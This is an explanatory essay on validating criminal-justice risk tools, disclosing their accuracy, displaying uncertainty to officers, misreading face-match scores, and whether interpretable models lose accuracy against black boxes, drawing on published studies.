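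Because police detect offences unevenly, their records can distort the ranking of people by risk instead of understating everyone's risk equally. For example, if 300 of 1,000 people reoffend in each of two districts, and police catch 60% of the offenders in one and 40% in the other, the records will show 180 arrests and 120. A tool that gave the two groups risks of 18% and 12% would pass a calibration test perfectly, although both groups behave identically. The gap can grow with crime maps. Jorgensen and colleagues cite research on feedback loops, in which extra patrols in an already heavily policed area lead to more recorded crime there, and the next forecast then leads to still more patrols.

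A tool should also disclose how serious the arrests it predicts are. *How Much Risk, and Risk of What?* (2026), a study of more than 15,000 felony defendants in New Mexico, points out that much research on pretrial rearrest groups serious felonies with petty misdemeanours. An officer who reads "30% risk of rearrest" may picture an assault even if most of the arrests behind the figure were for minor offences.

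A service also changes the outcome when it acts on a score, as the police do when they protect a woman whom VioGén rates as high risk. In Multnomah County, people with higher PSA scores get closer monitoring, up to a weekly phone call and possibly a monthly meeting. The 32.4% rearrest rate in the top group is therefore the rate under whatever monitoring those people received. Without that monitoring, the rate might have been higher, or it might have been lower if closer contact reveals more breaches. Lovins and Magnuson left the effects of monitoring to a separate study.

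The response to a score can also cause the crime that the score predicted. *Making a Murderer* (Khosrowi and van Basshuysen, 2023) describes a hypothetical 18-year-old, Terrell, who has no record but receives a high risk score. The judge sends him to prison because of the score, and there he joins a gang for protection. After his release, he kills a man for the gang. A validation study would count this as a correct prediction, because Terrell scored high and then committed a violent crime.

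Their argument holds in practice only if scores influence sentences and imprisonment makes some people more likely to offend. To show that scores influence sentences, they cite the case of Eric Loomis, whose judge in Wisconsin mentioned his scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, among the reasons for ruling out probation. The court later maintained that it would have imposed the same sentence without considering the scores. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen reply that it should have asked whether the sentence would have been the same if the scores had been different. On the effect of imprisonment, they point to studies in which people who went to prison reoffended more than similar people who did not.

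This shows that a score can help cause the outcome it predicts, but not how often that happens. The danger is smaller where judges don't use the score to detain anyone, as in Multnomah County. Comparing scores with later arrests can't measure the effect, because the records would look the same whether the tool correctly predicted an offence or helped cause it. A service could learn more by withholding the score in a random share of cases and comparing the outcomes, if this didn't put victims at risk.

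### What to put in the disclosure

An officer needs the following information, and so does anyone who later reviews her decision:

- The predicted outcome and the period. "Risk of reoffending" is too vague. "A jail booking for a new arrest before the case closes" is clear, and the service should add how many of the recorded events were serious.
- Results for each band, as counts as well as percentages, with the base rate next to them. If a band held only 20 people in the validation study, the reader should be able to see that.
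- Sensitivity, false-positive rate and positive predictive value for each relevant group. The service should also name the groups that nobody has tested. Lovins and Magnuson had too few Asian, Native American and Pacific Islander defendants to draw any conclusion about them.
- The date and place of the last validation, who carried it out, and whether they tested the software that officers use.
- The conditions in which accuracy falls, such as felony cases for the PSA.
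- What the service did with the people it scored, including how many it detained, monitored or protected.

Even a carefully built tool can be less accurate in a new place. When Beaudry, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested OxRec on English data in *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England*, it systematically underestimated the chance of reoffending. After they updated the model, its calibration was good. According to UNM Institute for Social Research's *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico*, places that adopt the PSA still have to check whether it works for them, even though its developers used about 750,000 cases from 300 jurisdictions.

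A tool's age is a less reliable warning sign. OGRS3's developers built it on people from early 2002, yet for those starting supervision in 2018 it overestimated reoffending by only 3.8 percentage points overall. Periodic checks are still worthwhile because, as Craik and colleagues warn, tools may perform less well as patterns of reoffending change. OGRS3 did much worse when Craik and colleagues applied it to people already partway through their supervision. It overestimated reoffending by 17 percentage points in the high-risk band because it does not account for the months a person has spent in the community without a new offence. A probation officer could not work this out from the formula's date or an AUC, but if told, she could discount an old score for a man who had stayed out of trouble for a year.

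Questions about a tool's accuracy should cover its software, because a study of the published formula would have missed OxRec's failure in the Netherlands. Validators should therefore test the scores that officers saw and recalculate a sample of them by hand.

Few police forces publish figures like these. Jorgensen and colleagues counted only two police entries in the UK's public register of algorithmic tools as of 2025. Police staff and community representatives at their workshop repeatedly raised the question of whether a tool works, and for whom. A force can't answer that question for the public without such figures.

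### Can officers use the figures?

The case for disclosure is that officers need to know how accurate a tool is to weigh its score against other evidence. In the invented example, the tool flags 70% of offenders and 20% of non-offenders. A flag is therefore 3.5 times as likely for an offender, and should multiply the odds that someone is an offender by 3.5. Starting from odds of 5 to 95, this gives 17.5 to 95, which is the 15.6% in the table.

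Now suppose the officer has her own evidence, such as a credible new report of threats, and puts the man's risk at 30% before she sees the flag. The flag changes the odds from 3:7 to 10.5:7, so her estimate should rise to 60%. Nobody expects her to do this sum on duty, but unless she knows roughly how often the tool is wrong, she has no basis for choosing 60% over 35% or 95%. She also needs to know what went into the score, because if the records the tool used already included the threats, she would be counting them twice.

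One objection is that we can learn little about one person from figures about groups. Lovins and Magnuson partly agree, stating that the PSA does not give the probability that a single person will miss court or have a new arrest. Among the 2,250 flagged people in the example, some may have almost no risk and others a very high risk, and the tool can't distinguish between them. The man may also belong to several groups with different rates, depending on which characteristics define the group.

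Accuracy figures describe groups rather than individuals, so they need careful wording. "Of 100 people with this result, about 16 committed a violent offence" is a statement about the past that anyone can check, while "this man has a 16% chance" claims more than the data support. This limit is also a reason not to detain somebody on a score alone, but it is a weak reason to hide the figures, because the label "high risk" comes from the same group statistics. An officer who sees only the label is still judging the man by his group, without knowing how many people in that group commit no violent offence.

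The other objection is that officers will misread the numbers, and some surely will. The most likely mistake is to hear that a tool "catches 70% of offenders" and conclude that a flagged man has a 70% chance of offending. But withholding the numbers doesn't prevent misreading, because people misread risk bands too. Partnership on AI's *Requirement 4* warns that users may assume a five-point scale divides the range of risk evenly, so that the top level means a risk of 80% to 100%. It cites a 2018 study by Eckhouse and colleagues of the pretrial tool that US federal courts use, in which only 35% of people at the highest level missed court or had a new arrest.

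To reduce misreading, the officer's screen could show only the count for the person's risk band and the base rate, leaving sensitivity, AUC and the group comparisons to a longer document for supervisors, defence lawyers and auditors. Experiments are needed to find out how people react when a screen also displays uncertainty. Partnership on AI has called for studies of whether error bands make judges more or less willing to follow a prediction.

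Sometimes better wording won't be enough. A judge who saw the PSA's violence flag would find it hard to disregard, even with a note that nine in ten flagged people had no later arrest for violence. Multnomah's courts kept the flag off the report that judges receive, and Lovins and Magnuson's results supported that decision.

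## Does showing uncertainty make officers less overconfident?

An officer can learn from a validation study how often a tool is right in general, but not which of today's five alerts she should doubt most. To judge that, she needs to know how uncertain each score is. Many designers hope that officers who see this will rely on the more certain scores and think harder about the rest.

When a tool gives yes-or-no answers, its overall accuracy is easy to distinguish from its confidence in a single answer. It may be right in 80% of all cases, yet have 95% confidence in one answer and 55% in another. Risk scores are more confusing because they are already probabilities. A 15% risk of violence means an 85% probability that there will be none. How reliable the 15% is depends on how many past cases resembled this one. The screen could show 15% whether the developers had data on 10,000 similar men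 or on 20.

### Six ways to display uncertainty

Suppose 16 of 100 people with a certain result went on to commit a violent offence. A designer could present that result in several ways, and officers could misread any of them.

| Format | On the screen | Possible misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal band | "High risk" | Most people in this band will offend |
| Percentage | "16% risk" | The figure measures this man, not people with his score |
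| Frequency | "Of 100 people with this result, 16 committed a violent offence" | He must be one of the 16 |
| Interval | "10% to 24%" | His own risk lies in this range |
| Prediction set | "Violence or no violence" | Both are equally likely |
| Refusal | "No score: too few similar cases" | He is low risk |

Grouping scores into bands hides the most detail. Partnership on AI reports that the lowest category in Colorado's pretrial tool covers scores of 0 to 17, while the highest covers a wider range, 51 to 82. In the highest category, the "public safety rate" was 58% and the court appearance rate was 51%. These figures compare the labels with what defendants did, but don't measure what judges believed when they read the labels.

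Intervals pose a different problem, because an officer could easily take a narrow range as a sign that the prediction about an individual is certain. The range of 10% to 24% in the table is a 95% interval for the group's rate, based on 100 past cases. With 1,600 offenders among 10,000 past cases, it would shrink to about 15% to 17%. That would be a precise estimate of the group's rate, but it wouldn't make it any clearer whether this man will offend.

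Designers can also have the system state its uncertainty in words. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested an AI that hedged some of its answers in the first person. People became less confident in the AI and agreed with it less often, and their own answers became more accurate. The researchers attributed this gain to less overreliance, although people still followed some of the AI's wrong answers.

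The bluntest option is to withhold the score. This prevents an officer from following a poorly founded number, but she must then judge the hardest cases without one. Withholding the score helps only if she knows something about those cases that the tool doesn't take into account.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a method for producing prediction sets, which are lists of possible answers. It guarantees, for example, that the set will contain the true answer in at least 90% of cases. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor or its probabilities aren't calibrated.

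To get it, developers set aside, say, 999 past cases that they didn't use to build the model. For each case, they subtract the probability the model gave to what actually happened from 1. If a man reoffended and the model had given that a 20% chance, his case gets an error of 0.8. They then sort the 999 errors from smallest to largest and use the 900th, say 0.7, as the cut-off.

For a new man, the software lists every outcome with a probability of at least 30%, that is, an error of no more than 0.7. If the model gives him a 15% risk of offending, the list contains only "no offence". At 45%, it contains both outcomes, and the officer learns that the tool can't rule out either.

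If the new man's case arises in the same way as the 999 old ones, his error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of falling within the first 900, in which case the set contains what will happen. The 90% guarantee holds even for a poor model, but more of that model's sets contain both answers. Those sets are always correct, but they don't help an officer judge which outcome is more likely.

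The 90% is an average over everyone the tool scores, so coverage can be much lower for the people who go on to commit violence. Suppose 500 of 10,000 people will commit a violent offence. If the sets contain the true outcome for 8,930 of the 9,500 non-offenders but only 70 of the 500 offenders, they are right for 9,000 people. The supplier could then truthfully advertise 90% coverage, even though the tool had ruled out violence for 430 of the 500 people who went on to commit it.

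Even the sets with one answer are less reliable than the overall figure suggests. If half of all sets contain both outcomes, those sets can't be wrong, so all the errors fall in the other half. When an officer sees a single answer from a "90%" tool, that answer may then have a one-in-five chance of being wrong.

Developers can reduce the first problem by finding separate cut-offs for offenders and non-offenders, or for men and women. Each group then gets its own guarantee, if it has enough past cases. Developers can't do this for an individual, because no set of past cases exactly matches one person. The guarantee also no longer holds if new cases stop resembling the old ones, which might happen when a police force changes whom it arrests or buys a tool calibrated in another city.

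### Do people follow a displayed confidence?

An early test found that people relied on a model more when its stated confidence was higher, but that this didn't make their decisions more accurate. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) recruited 72 online workers to guess from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice rounds, each participant judged 40 people, first alone and then with help from a model. Half of the participants were told how many times out of 10 the model was correct on similar people. All participants earned 5 cents for each correct final answer and lost 2 cents for each wrong one.

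Participants who saw no confidence figure adopted the model's answer about equally often whether its confidence was high or low. Those who saw the figure adopted the answer much more often when confidence was above 80%. Designers hope for this pattern, but final accuracy didn't improve significantly.

The reason seems to be that the people and the model found the same cases hard. Participants working alone were right 65% of the time and the model 75%, and they were less accurate than the model even where it was least sure. For example, if a tool is right in 60% of the cases it is unsure about and a person would be right in 55% of them, she will make more mistakes by relying on her own judgement in those cases. Some participants also saw the person's marital status, which the model lacked, but this didn't give them enough of an advantage. Each version of the experiment had only nine people,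 so it could also have missed a modest gain. A police officer who has spoken to the victim may know much more that is missing from the data, so the result may not apply to her.

Stating a tool's overall accuracy has not proved more effective. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), 94 students decided whether two photographs showed the same man, with advice from a face-matching program. The screen gave the program's accuracy as 95%, 70% or unknown, but the program was the same throughout and was right about 93% of the time. The students scored highest when the accuracy was given as unknown, but the differences between the three labels were not significant. Under every label, they did much worse when the program was wrong than when it was right, and worse than they did without the program. In *Supporting Calibrated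 Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants got only about half of the answers right with help from an AI, although they knew it had been right about 76% of the time in the past.

People may need to know why a tool is unsure. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), Warren, Sun and colleagues tested this with 208 online participants. The study also forms a chapter of Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). Participants checked eight factual claims with an AI that gave a verdict, a certainty percentage and two documents as evidence. One group read which passages in the documents had made the AI more or less certain, another read why it had reached its verdict, and a third got no explanation. For each claim, participants could use the verdict or choose to do more research.

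| | Certainty explained | Verdict explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 71% | 76% | 73% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 32% | 39% | 36% |

The differences between the groups are small enough to be due to chance, and participants in all three groups were about equally confident in their own decisions. Some participants found the explanations of certainty contradictory and confusing. Because all three groups saw the percentage, the experiment can't show whether the percentage helped.

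The percentage did influence participants, though. They used 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and 47% of the low-certainty ones. Warren and colleagues had chosen the eight claims so that the AI was wrong equally often at high and low certainty, so the percentage could not help participants judge which verdicts were correct. Officers using a miscalibrated tool would be in the same position.

The certainty figure was also hard to interpret. The researchers calculated it from entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible answers, so it can fall below 50% even for the answer with the highest probability. One verdict read "False" with 31% certainty. Because the choice was between true and false, a reader could reasonably conclude that the claim was 69% likely to be true. A screen should therefore state what a certainty figure is a percentage of.

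*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports a similar result in another profession. Explanations of the AI's advice drew users' visual attention but did not significantly change how much advice they accepted or how confident they were in their decisions.

### Fitting the tool's confidence to the officer's

*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) proves that even a perfectly calibrated probability can lead a sensible officer to worse decisions than she could have made with the same information. This happens when the tool's confidence is not aligned with the officer's own.

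Suppose a tool gives 500 men a 20% risk of violence and another 500 a 40% risk. Before seeing each man's score, an officer records whether she is worried about him. The cells show how many of the men later commit violence.

| | Officer worried | Officer not worried | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 20% | 70 of 100 (70%) | 30 of 400 (7.5%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |
| Score of 40% | 110 of 250 (44%) | 90 of 250 (36%) | 200 of 500 (40%) |

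The tool is calibrated, and the officer's worry is informative too, since 51% of the men who worry her commit violence, compared with 18% of the others. But among the men who worry her, those with lower scores are more likely to commit violence. This could happen if she worries about low-scoring men because of recent threats that aren't in the tool's data, and about high-scoring men because of old convictions already included in their scores.

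If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, an officer should intervene whenever the risk is above 50%. The best rule is then to intervene only with the 100 worrying men who score 20%, which gives 740 correct decisions out of 1,000. Hardly anyone would think of that rule. An officer who reads the score in the natural way, taking a higher score as a stronger reason to act, will also intervene with the worrying men who score 40%. She will make at most 710 correct decisions, 30 fewer than under the best rule.

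Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose calibrating the tool separately for each level of the officer's confidence. The officer would record her view first, and the tool would then show 70%, 7.5%, 44% or 36%, depending on the score and her view. She could then follow the natural rule and get all 740 right. The service would need enough past cases with known outcomes at each level of confidence, and different officers would have to mean much the same thing by "worried".

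The proof shows that such mismatches can exist, not that they are common. The researchers also reanalysed 15,063 judgements by 471 Americans in four tasks. Participants helped by an AI outperformed the AI alone only when identifying cities from pictures, where the two kinds of confidence fitted together almost perfectly. Across the other three tasks, a closer fit did not consistently go with better performance. The fit was worst when participants guessed people's incomes, yet they did almost as well as the AI. When dating paintings, they did much worse than the AI, although the fit was much better. The four tasks differ in too many ways to settle the question, and the researchers urged caution about their conclusions.

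In an experiment reported in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025), 703 people played a card game. Each player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black cards, guessed the colour of a card drawn at random, and could revise the guess after seeing a calibrated AI's confidence that the card was red. The researchers chose which cards players saw to vary how well the AI's confidence matched the players' own. In the group with the poorest match, the visible cards misled players, and the AI's confidence did little to correct this.

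When a player's first guess was poor, the chance of ending with the best guess was at least 15 percentage points higher in the groups with a good fit. But a police service couldn't reproduce that gain by redesigning a screen, because the players in those groups had seen different cards. The more relevant comparison kept the cards the same and used separate calibration to change only the AI's figures. The gain was about 2 percentage points, and it was uncertain for players whose first guess was poor. The researchers expect a larger gain from finer calibration with more data. A theoretical follow-up, *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026), adds that a perfect fit would make learning the best decision rule more efficient.

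### What a face-match score means

Face-match scores are especially easy to misread, because a similarity of 98 out of 100 looks like a 98% chance that two images show the same person. The program that Kokje and colleagues used calculates a distance between two faces, which ranges from 0 to 1 but is not a probability, and reports a mismatch when the distance is above 0.40. Two pairs with distances of 0.39 and 0.41 therefore get opposite results, although they are almost equally alike.

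Police cannot convert a similarity score into the probability that a match is correct without knowing how many other faces could have scored as high. Suppose a program wrongly puts one in 100,000 unrelated faces above its alert threshold, and police search a million photographs. They should expect about ten alerts for innocent people. If the program also finds the culprit's photograph, about one alert in 11 is right, but if that photograph is not in the database, every alert is wrong. The top score could be 98 in either case, and a larger database makes a very close lookalike more likely.

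Angela Lipps spent months in jail after a face recognition search. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail for an assault he did not commit, after software matched him to the suspect.

In one experiment, scores changed how alike faces looked to participants. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, showed 149 online participants a surveillance picture of a robber next to three candidates, all presumably innocent. They assigned the candidates scores of 98, 90 and 84 at random, which separated the effect of the score from the effect of the face. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the resemblance at 4.2 for the candidate with the 98, 3.6 for the 90 and 3.2 for the 84.

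The score didn't change whom participants accused. Of the 110 who picked a candidate, about a third chose the candidate with each score. All three scores were high, so participants may have felt free to choose any of the candidates. Everyone saw scores, so we can't tell from this experiment whether fewer people would have accused someone if the scores had been hidden. Biographical details had more effect in a second task with other faces, where 51% of those who picked someone chose the man described as having committed similar crimes.

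In the third experiment by Kokje and colleagues, participants who saw a similarity rating next to the program's match-or-mismatch answer became more confident in their decisions and slightly more accurate overall, but no better at rejecting the program's wrong answers. An officer who becomes more confident without getting better at catching the program's errors is showing the overconfidence that the display was supposed to prevent.

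Stewart and Kukucka recommend hiding the scores and shuffling the candidates, or revealing the scores only after the examiner has recorded a decision and then documenting any change. Withholding the scores would not remove every such influence. In *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, participants' accuracy and confidence shifted towards the earlier verdict of a fictional face-recognition expert, and those who were good at recognising faces were no less affected.

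### From volunteers to officers

The experiments on income, fact-checking, cards and faces used online participants or students, not serving officers. Training may make less difference than one would hope. Stewart and Kukucka cite a study in which fingerprint examiners were given computer search results in random order and more often declared a match with whichever print was at the top. In another, misleading information affected experienced crime scene investigators as much as undergraduates. However, some evidence suggests that professional face examiners are more cautious than novices about declaring a match.

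A bigger difference is that Zhang and colleagues told participants after every round whether they and the model had been right, so participants could learn how far to trust "8 times out of 10". *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research by Rechkemmer and Yin, which found that the accuracy people observe affects their acceptance of an AI's answers more than its stated confidence does. An officer who refers a man for monitoring may never hear whether he offended, so she has little chance to discover that predictions a tool rates at 80% come true only 60% of the time.

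Researchers also have not tested whether officers would interpret an interval, a prediction set or a refusal to score as its designers intend. A police force could test this with old files whose outcomes it knows. Officers would give their own estimate, see the tool's result in a randomly assigned format, then make a decision and state how sure they are. Some results would have to be wrong, including some shown with high confidence, because a high confidence figure makes an error harder to catch.

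## Must a tool give up accuracy to be explainable?

A confidence figure can indicate that a score may be wrong, but not why. With an interpretable model, an officer could follow the whole calculation and see, for instance, that it left out last week's threats. Many developers still prefer black-box models because they expect interpretable ones to make more mistakes. Researchers call this supposed loss of accuracy the accuracy-explainability trade-off.

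The claim that explainable tools are less accurate can be tested if it means that the best interpretable model predicts new cases worse than the best black-box model when both are built from the same past cases to predict the same outcome. The comparison must use the best model of each kind. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, asks whether it would be fair to compare a decision-tree method from 1984 with a neural network from 2018 and blame the difference on interpretability. She was criticising a well-known chart from DARPA, the US military's research agency, on which accuracy falls smoothly as models become easier to explain. The chart has no numbers on its axes and is not based on data. Zocholl and colleagues at Europol print a similar chart, adapted from a later article on the same DARPA programme, but they label it "qualitative"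 and add that the trade-off depends on the task.

The claim that a tool must give up accuracy to be explainable is about complexity, not secrecy. COMPAS, the commercial tool from the Loomis case, is a black box because its owner keeps the formula secret. According to Rudin, the COMPAS documentation suggests that people could follow the formula if they saw it. Publishing it might cost the company its licence fees, but it would not change the tool's predictions.

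### Many models, almost equally good

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She begins by observing that very different methods often predict about equally well from the same table of data. All the models whose accuracy is within, say, one percentage point of the best form the Rashomon set, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

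A limited number of past cases isn't enough to identify one model as correct, so there are often many models nearly as accurate as the best one. If these models also differ a good deal in their predictions, some of them are probably close to a simple model. That simple model would then be nearly as accurate as the best one too.

Even a huge set of equally accurate models may not contain one that people can understand. Millions of neural networks might recognise faces equally well, for example, without anyone being able to follow the calculations of any of them. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves that simpler models exist in such a set, but only under certain assumptions. Developers therefore have a good reason to look for a simple model, but no guarantee that they will find one.

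Looking takes effort. One approach is to search for the model with the lowest value of

error + λ × size,

where the error is the share of past cases the model gets wrong, the size is its number of rules, and λ is the price of a rule. If λ is 0.01, the search adds a rule only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. The number of possible rule lists is enormous, so a naive search would never finish. Rudin reports that a method called CORELS found the best list for data from Broward County, Florida, in under a minute. The list has three rules and predicts an arrest within two years for:

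- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

On the same data, COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors, had similar rates of correct and false alarms.

However, Agarwal, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, proves that within a formal framework for building simple classifiers, every simple classifier can be replaced by a more complex one that is both more accurate and fairer. This does not contradict Rudin, because the improvement might be tiny. Researchers have to build both kinds of model and compare them to find out how large it is.

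### Twelve predictions in Florida and Kentucky

*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) is the most detailed comparison for criminal justice. Rudin co-wrote it, so it is not an independent check of her argument. The researchers used records of 1,954 people in Broward County and 250,778 in Kentucky to predict six kinds of reoffending (any, violent, drug, property, felony and misdemeanour) within six months and within two years. Any new charge counted as reoffending in Broward, but only charges that led to a conviction counted in Kentucky.

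They tested five methods they class as non-interpretable and four they class as interpretable, along with the COMPAS and PSA scores. The table gives some of their AUCs for reoffending within two years.

| Model | How it works | Kentucky, any | Kentucky, violent | Broward, any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Adds up many small decision trees | 0.759 | 0.784 | 0.655 |
| Random forest | Averages many decision trees | 0.753 | 0.777 | 0.658 |
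| Logistic regression | Adds up weighted variables | 0.745 | 0.768 | 0.670 |
| Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) | Adds up one curve per variable and a few for pairs | 0.751 | 0.777 | 0.664 |
| Additive stumps | Adds up weighted yes-or-no conditions | 0.748 | 0.770 | 0.651 |
| RiskSLIM | Short points table | 0.708 | 0.744 | 0.624 |
| PSA | Points table already in use | 0.711 | 0.743 | 0.605 |
| COMPAS | Secret formula | – | – | 0.631 |

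In Broward, the two black-box models built from many decision trees did slightly worse than EBM. But the order of the top models could be due to chance, because with so few people the results varied by about 0.02 from one test sample to another.

The results were clearer in Kentucky, where XGBoost beat the best interpretable model on all 12 outcomes, by between 0.004 and 0.015. Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretable models can predict as well as black boxes. That is a fair practical summary, but choosing an interpretable model still meant giving up some accuracy on every outcome. Whether a loss that small matters remains in dispute.

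The loss also depends on how simple the model has to be. EBM came within 0.008 of XGBoost for reoffending of any kind, but it can use every variable in the data, so reading the whole model may mean studying dozens of curves. The additive stumps model, a list of 28 conditions with decimal weights, lost 0.011. The points table lost 0.051. It uses only the number of prior arrests that led to a conviction, adding one point at two, another at three and another at five. An officer could work out the score in her head, which she couldn't do with the other two models. But everybody gets one of four scores, and the table can't rank people with the same score.

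If we set the tolerance for the Rashomon set at 0.01 of AUC, Kentucky's set includes the EBM but not the points table. The study therefore supports both the claim that interpretable models are just as accurate and the claim that simple scores are less accurate.

Wang and colleagues also report that most of their interpretable models outperformed the tools in use. The comparison favors the new models because they were fitted to local data, while the PSA and COMPAS were developed elsewhere. COMPAS's general score also appears to have been designed for people on parole, not people awaiting trial. Still, a model using little more than age and criminal history did better than COMPAS, so it is hard to argue that COMPAS's complexity or secrecy makes it more accurate.

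Where a model was trained mattered more than its type. An XGBoost model trained in Kentucky had an AUC of 0.617 for general reoffending in Broward, while an EBM trained in Broward reached 0.663 there. Part of that gap may come from different definitions of reoffending. Still, a police force choosing between a sophisticated model from another state and a readable one built from its own records should not assume that the sophisticated one is more accurate.

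AUC also measures only how well a tool ranks people. For violent reoffending in Kentucky, EBM ranked people better than the points table did, but people given higher probabilities by EBM did not consistently reoffend more often. The points table was approximately calibrated across the racial groups and for both sexes. A service that shows officers percentages could reasonably prefer the points table despite its lower AUC.

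### A larger gap in Georgia

In *Accuracy, Fairness, and Interpretability of Machine Learning Criminal Recidivism Models*, Ingram, Gursoy and Kakadiaris (2022) found a wider gap. They studied 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia between 2013 and 2015, of whom 58% committed another crime within three years. They trained eight models on about 70% of the people and tested them on the rest.

| Model | Classed as interpretable? | AUC | Correct predictions |
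|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | No | 0.81 | 74% |
| Random forest | No | 0.79 | 73% |
| LASSO | Yes | 0.77 | 71% |
| Neural network | No | 0.76 | 71% |
| Decision tree | Yes | 0.74 | 69% |

LASSO is a form of logistic regression that drops variables which contribute little. Its AUC was 0.04 lower than XGBoost's, and it made about 230 fewer correct predictions among the 7,807 people in the test, a difference too large to ignore. But LASSO did slightly better than the neural network, so the more complex model was not always the more accurate one. Ingram and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is "not always clear-cut".

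The study does not fully test the claim, because it includes no EBM or similar model. LASSO assumes that each extra unit of a variable has the same effect on the odds. In Georgia, the risk changed unevenly with the share of days a person had worked, and the effect of holding many jobs depended on that share. EBM can represent both patterns. In Kentucky, it closed a little under half of the gap between logistic regression and XGBoost. If it did the same in Georgia, a gap of about 0.02 would remain, though this is a rough extrapolation from another state.

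The two studies also differ on what counts as interpretable. Wang and colleagues classify LASSO as non-interpretable because in Kentucky it kept too many variables for a person to take in. Ingram and colleagues classify it as interpretable, along with a decision tree that has 64 end points. Researchers can't settle whether interpretable models are less accurate until they decide how long a formula an officer can be expected to read.

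A parole board could not get all of the accuracy the models achieved in Georgia. Some of the strongest predictors were how much people worked, how many jobs they held and how often they failed drug tests, all measured while they were already on parole. A probation officer might have this information during supervision, but a board deciding on release would not. Without it, the accuracy gap between the models could be larger or smaller.

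XGBoost's predictions are also harder to explain. Ingram and colleagues trained a LASSO model to imitate them, but it reproduced only 38% of their variation. An officer who relied on that simpler model to explain a score would often be misled. The most accurate models were also no fairer, although Agarwal's theorem might suggest they would be. The decision tree came closest to treating men and women equally, and the boosted models did comparatively badly on fairness by both sex and race.

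Neither study tried the newer neural networks that developers train in advance on large collections of tables. These might widen the gap.

### Why noise limits every model

Newer models, however sophisticated, can't predict what the data do not determine. Suppose 500 men each have a 20% chance of reoffending and another 500 each have a 60% chance, and nothing anyone could record beforehand distinguishes the men within a group. An ideal model would estimate both percentages exactly, and so predict no offence for the first group and an offence for the second. It would be correct for 400 men in the first group and 300 in the second, or 70% of the total.

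Its AUC would be only 0.71. Three-quarters of the 400 men who reoffend are in the 60% group, and so are a third of the 600 who do not. If we pair a reoffender with a non-reoffender at random, the reoffender has the higher score in 50% of pairs and the two tie in about 42%. Counting each tie as half gives 0.50 + 0.21 = 0.71. A single question that separates the two groups would reach the same AUC, and no black box can exceed it.

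Poor records lower the maximum achievable accuracy further. If police detect 60% of the offences in each group, the recorded rates fall to 12% and 36%. The ideal model's AUC for predicting recorded offences is then 0.66, even though the men offend at the same rates as before.

Noise also makes it harder to use a complex model's main advantage, its ability to learn subtle patterns. When outcomes depend heavily on chance, many apparent patterns are accidents that will not recur. Developers who test on fresh cases see this and restrain the model. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), again including Rudin, connect this with the Rashomon argument in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*. They show that, because of the way practitioners train models, noisier data lead to a larger share of the models under consideration being nearly as good as the best. They consider this a key reason why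 simple models often match black boxes on such data.

But a simple model does not necessarily reach the ceiling. XGBoost's AUC of 0.759 shows that Kentucky's ceiling is at least that high, and the three-line points table fell well short of it.

### Pictures, speech and free text

The trade-off between accuracy and explainability is easiest to defend for tasks that don't use tabular data. Zocholl and colleagues, who report no measurements of their own, maintain that interpretable models lack accuracy on complex tasks. They expect a decision tree and a neural network to do about equally well on simpler tasks, but point out that only the neural network can generate images or classify noisy data with very many variables. When an interpretable model works but has reached the limit of the patterns it can represent, they recommend weighing the risk that better understanding removes against the risk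 that lower accuracy adds.

Their mention of noise doesn't conflict with Semenova's result, because "noise" means something different in each paper. A blurred camera image is a noisy input, but the identity of the person in it is a fact that a powerful enough model may recover. With reoffending, the outcome itself is uncertain when the officer sees the score, and extra computing power can't remove that uncertainty.

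The inputs differ too. A person can judge whether "three earlier convictions" deserves a point, because it means something by itself. The brightness of one pixel means nothing until a model combines it with thousands of others, and much the same is true of an instant of recorded speech. A points table for pixels would be useless even if somebody could read it, so face matching has no equally accurate table to use in place of an accurate black box.

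Rudin replies that developers can make even image models partly interpretable. She describes a network that classifies birds by comparing parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures, such as the head or throat of a typical sparrow, and adding up the similarities. It was about as accurate as the black-box networks from which her colleagues derived it. A user can see which comparisons decided the result but not how the network calculated that two throats are alike, so the model is not fully interpretable. Telling bird species apart is also much easier than telling apart the faces of a million strangers.

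High accuracy on images can mislead. Rudin mentions a network for reading X-rays that picked up on the word "portable" printed on some of them, which revealed the type of machine rather than anything about the patient. Zocholl and colleagues give a policing example, in which a detector of faked images learns to recognise their size and file format. Such a model could score very well in the developer's test and fail on the next batch of evidence. A post-hoc explanation may expose a mistake this crude, even if it does not always describe the model faithfully.

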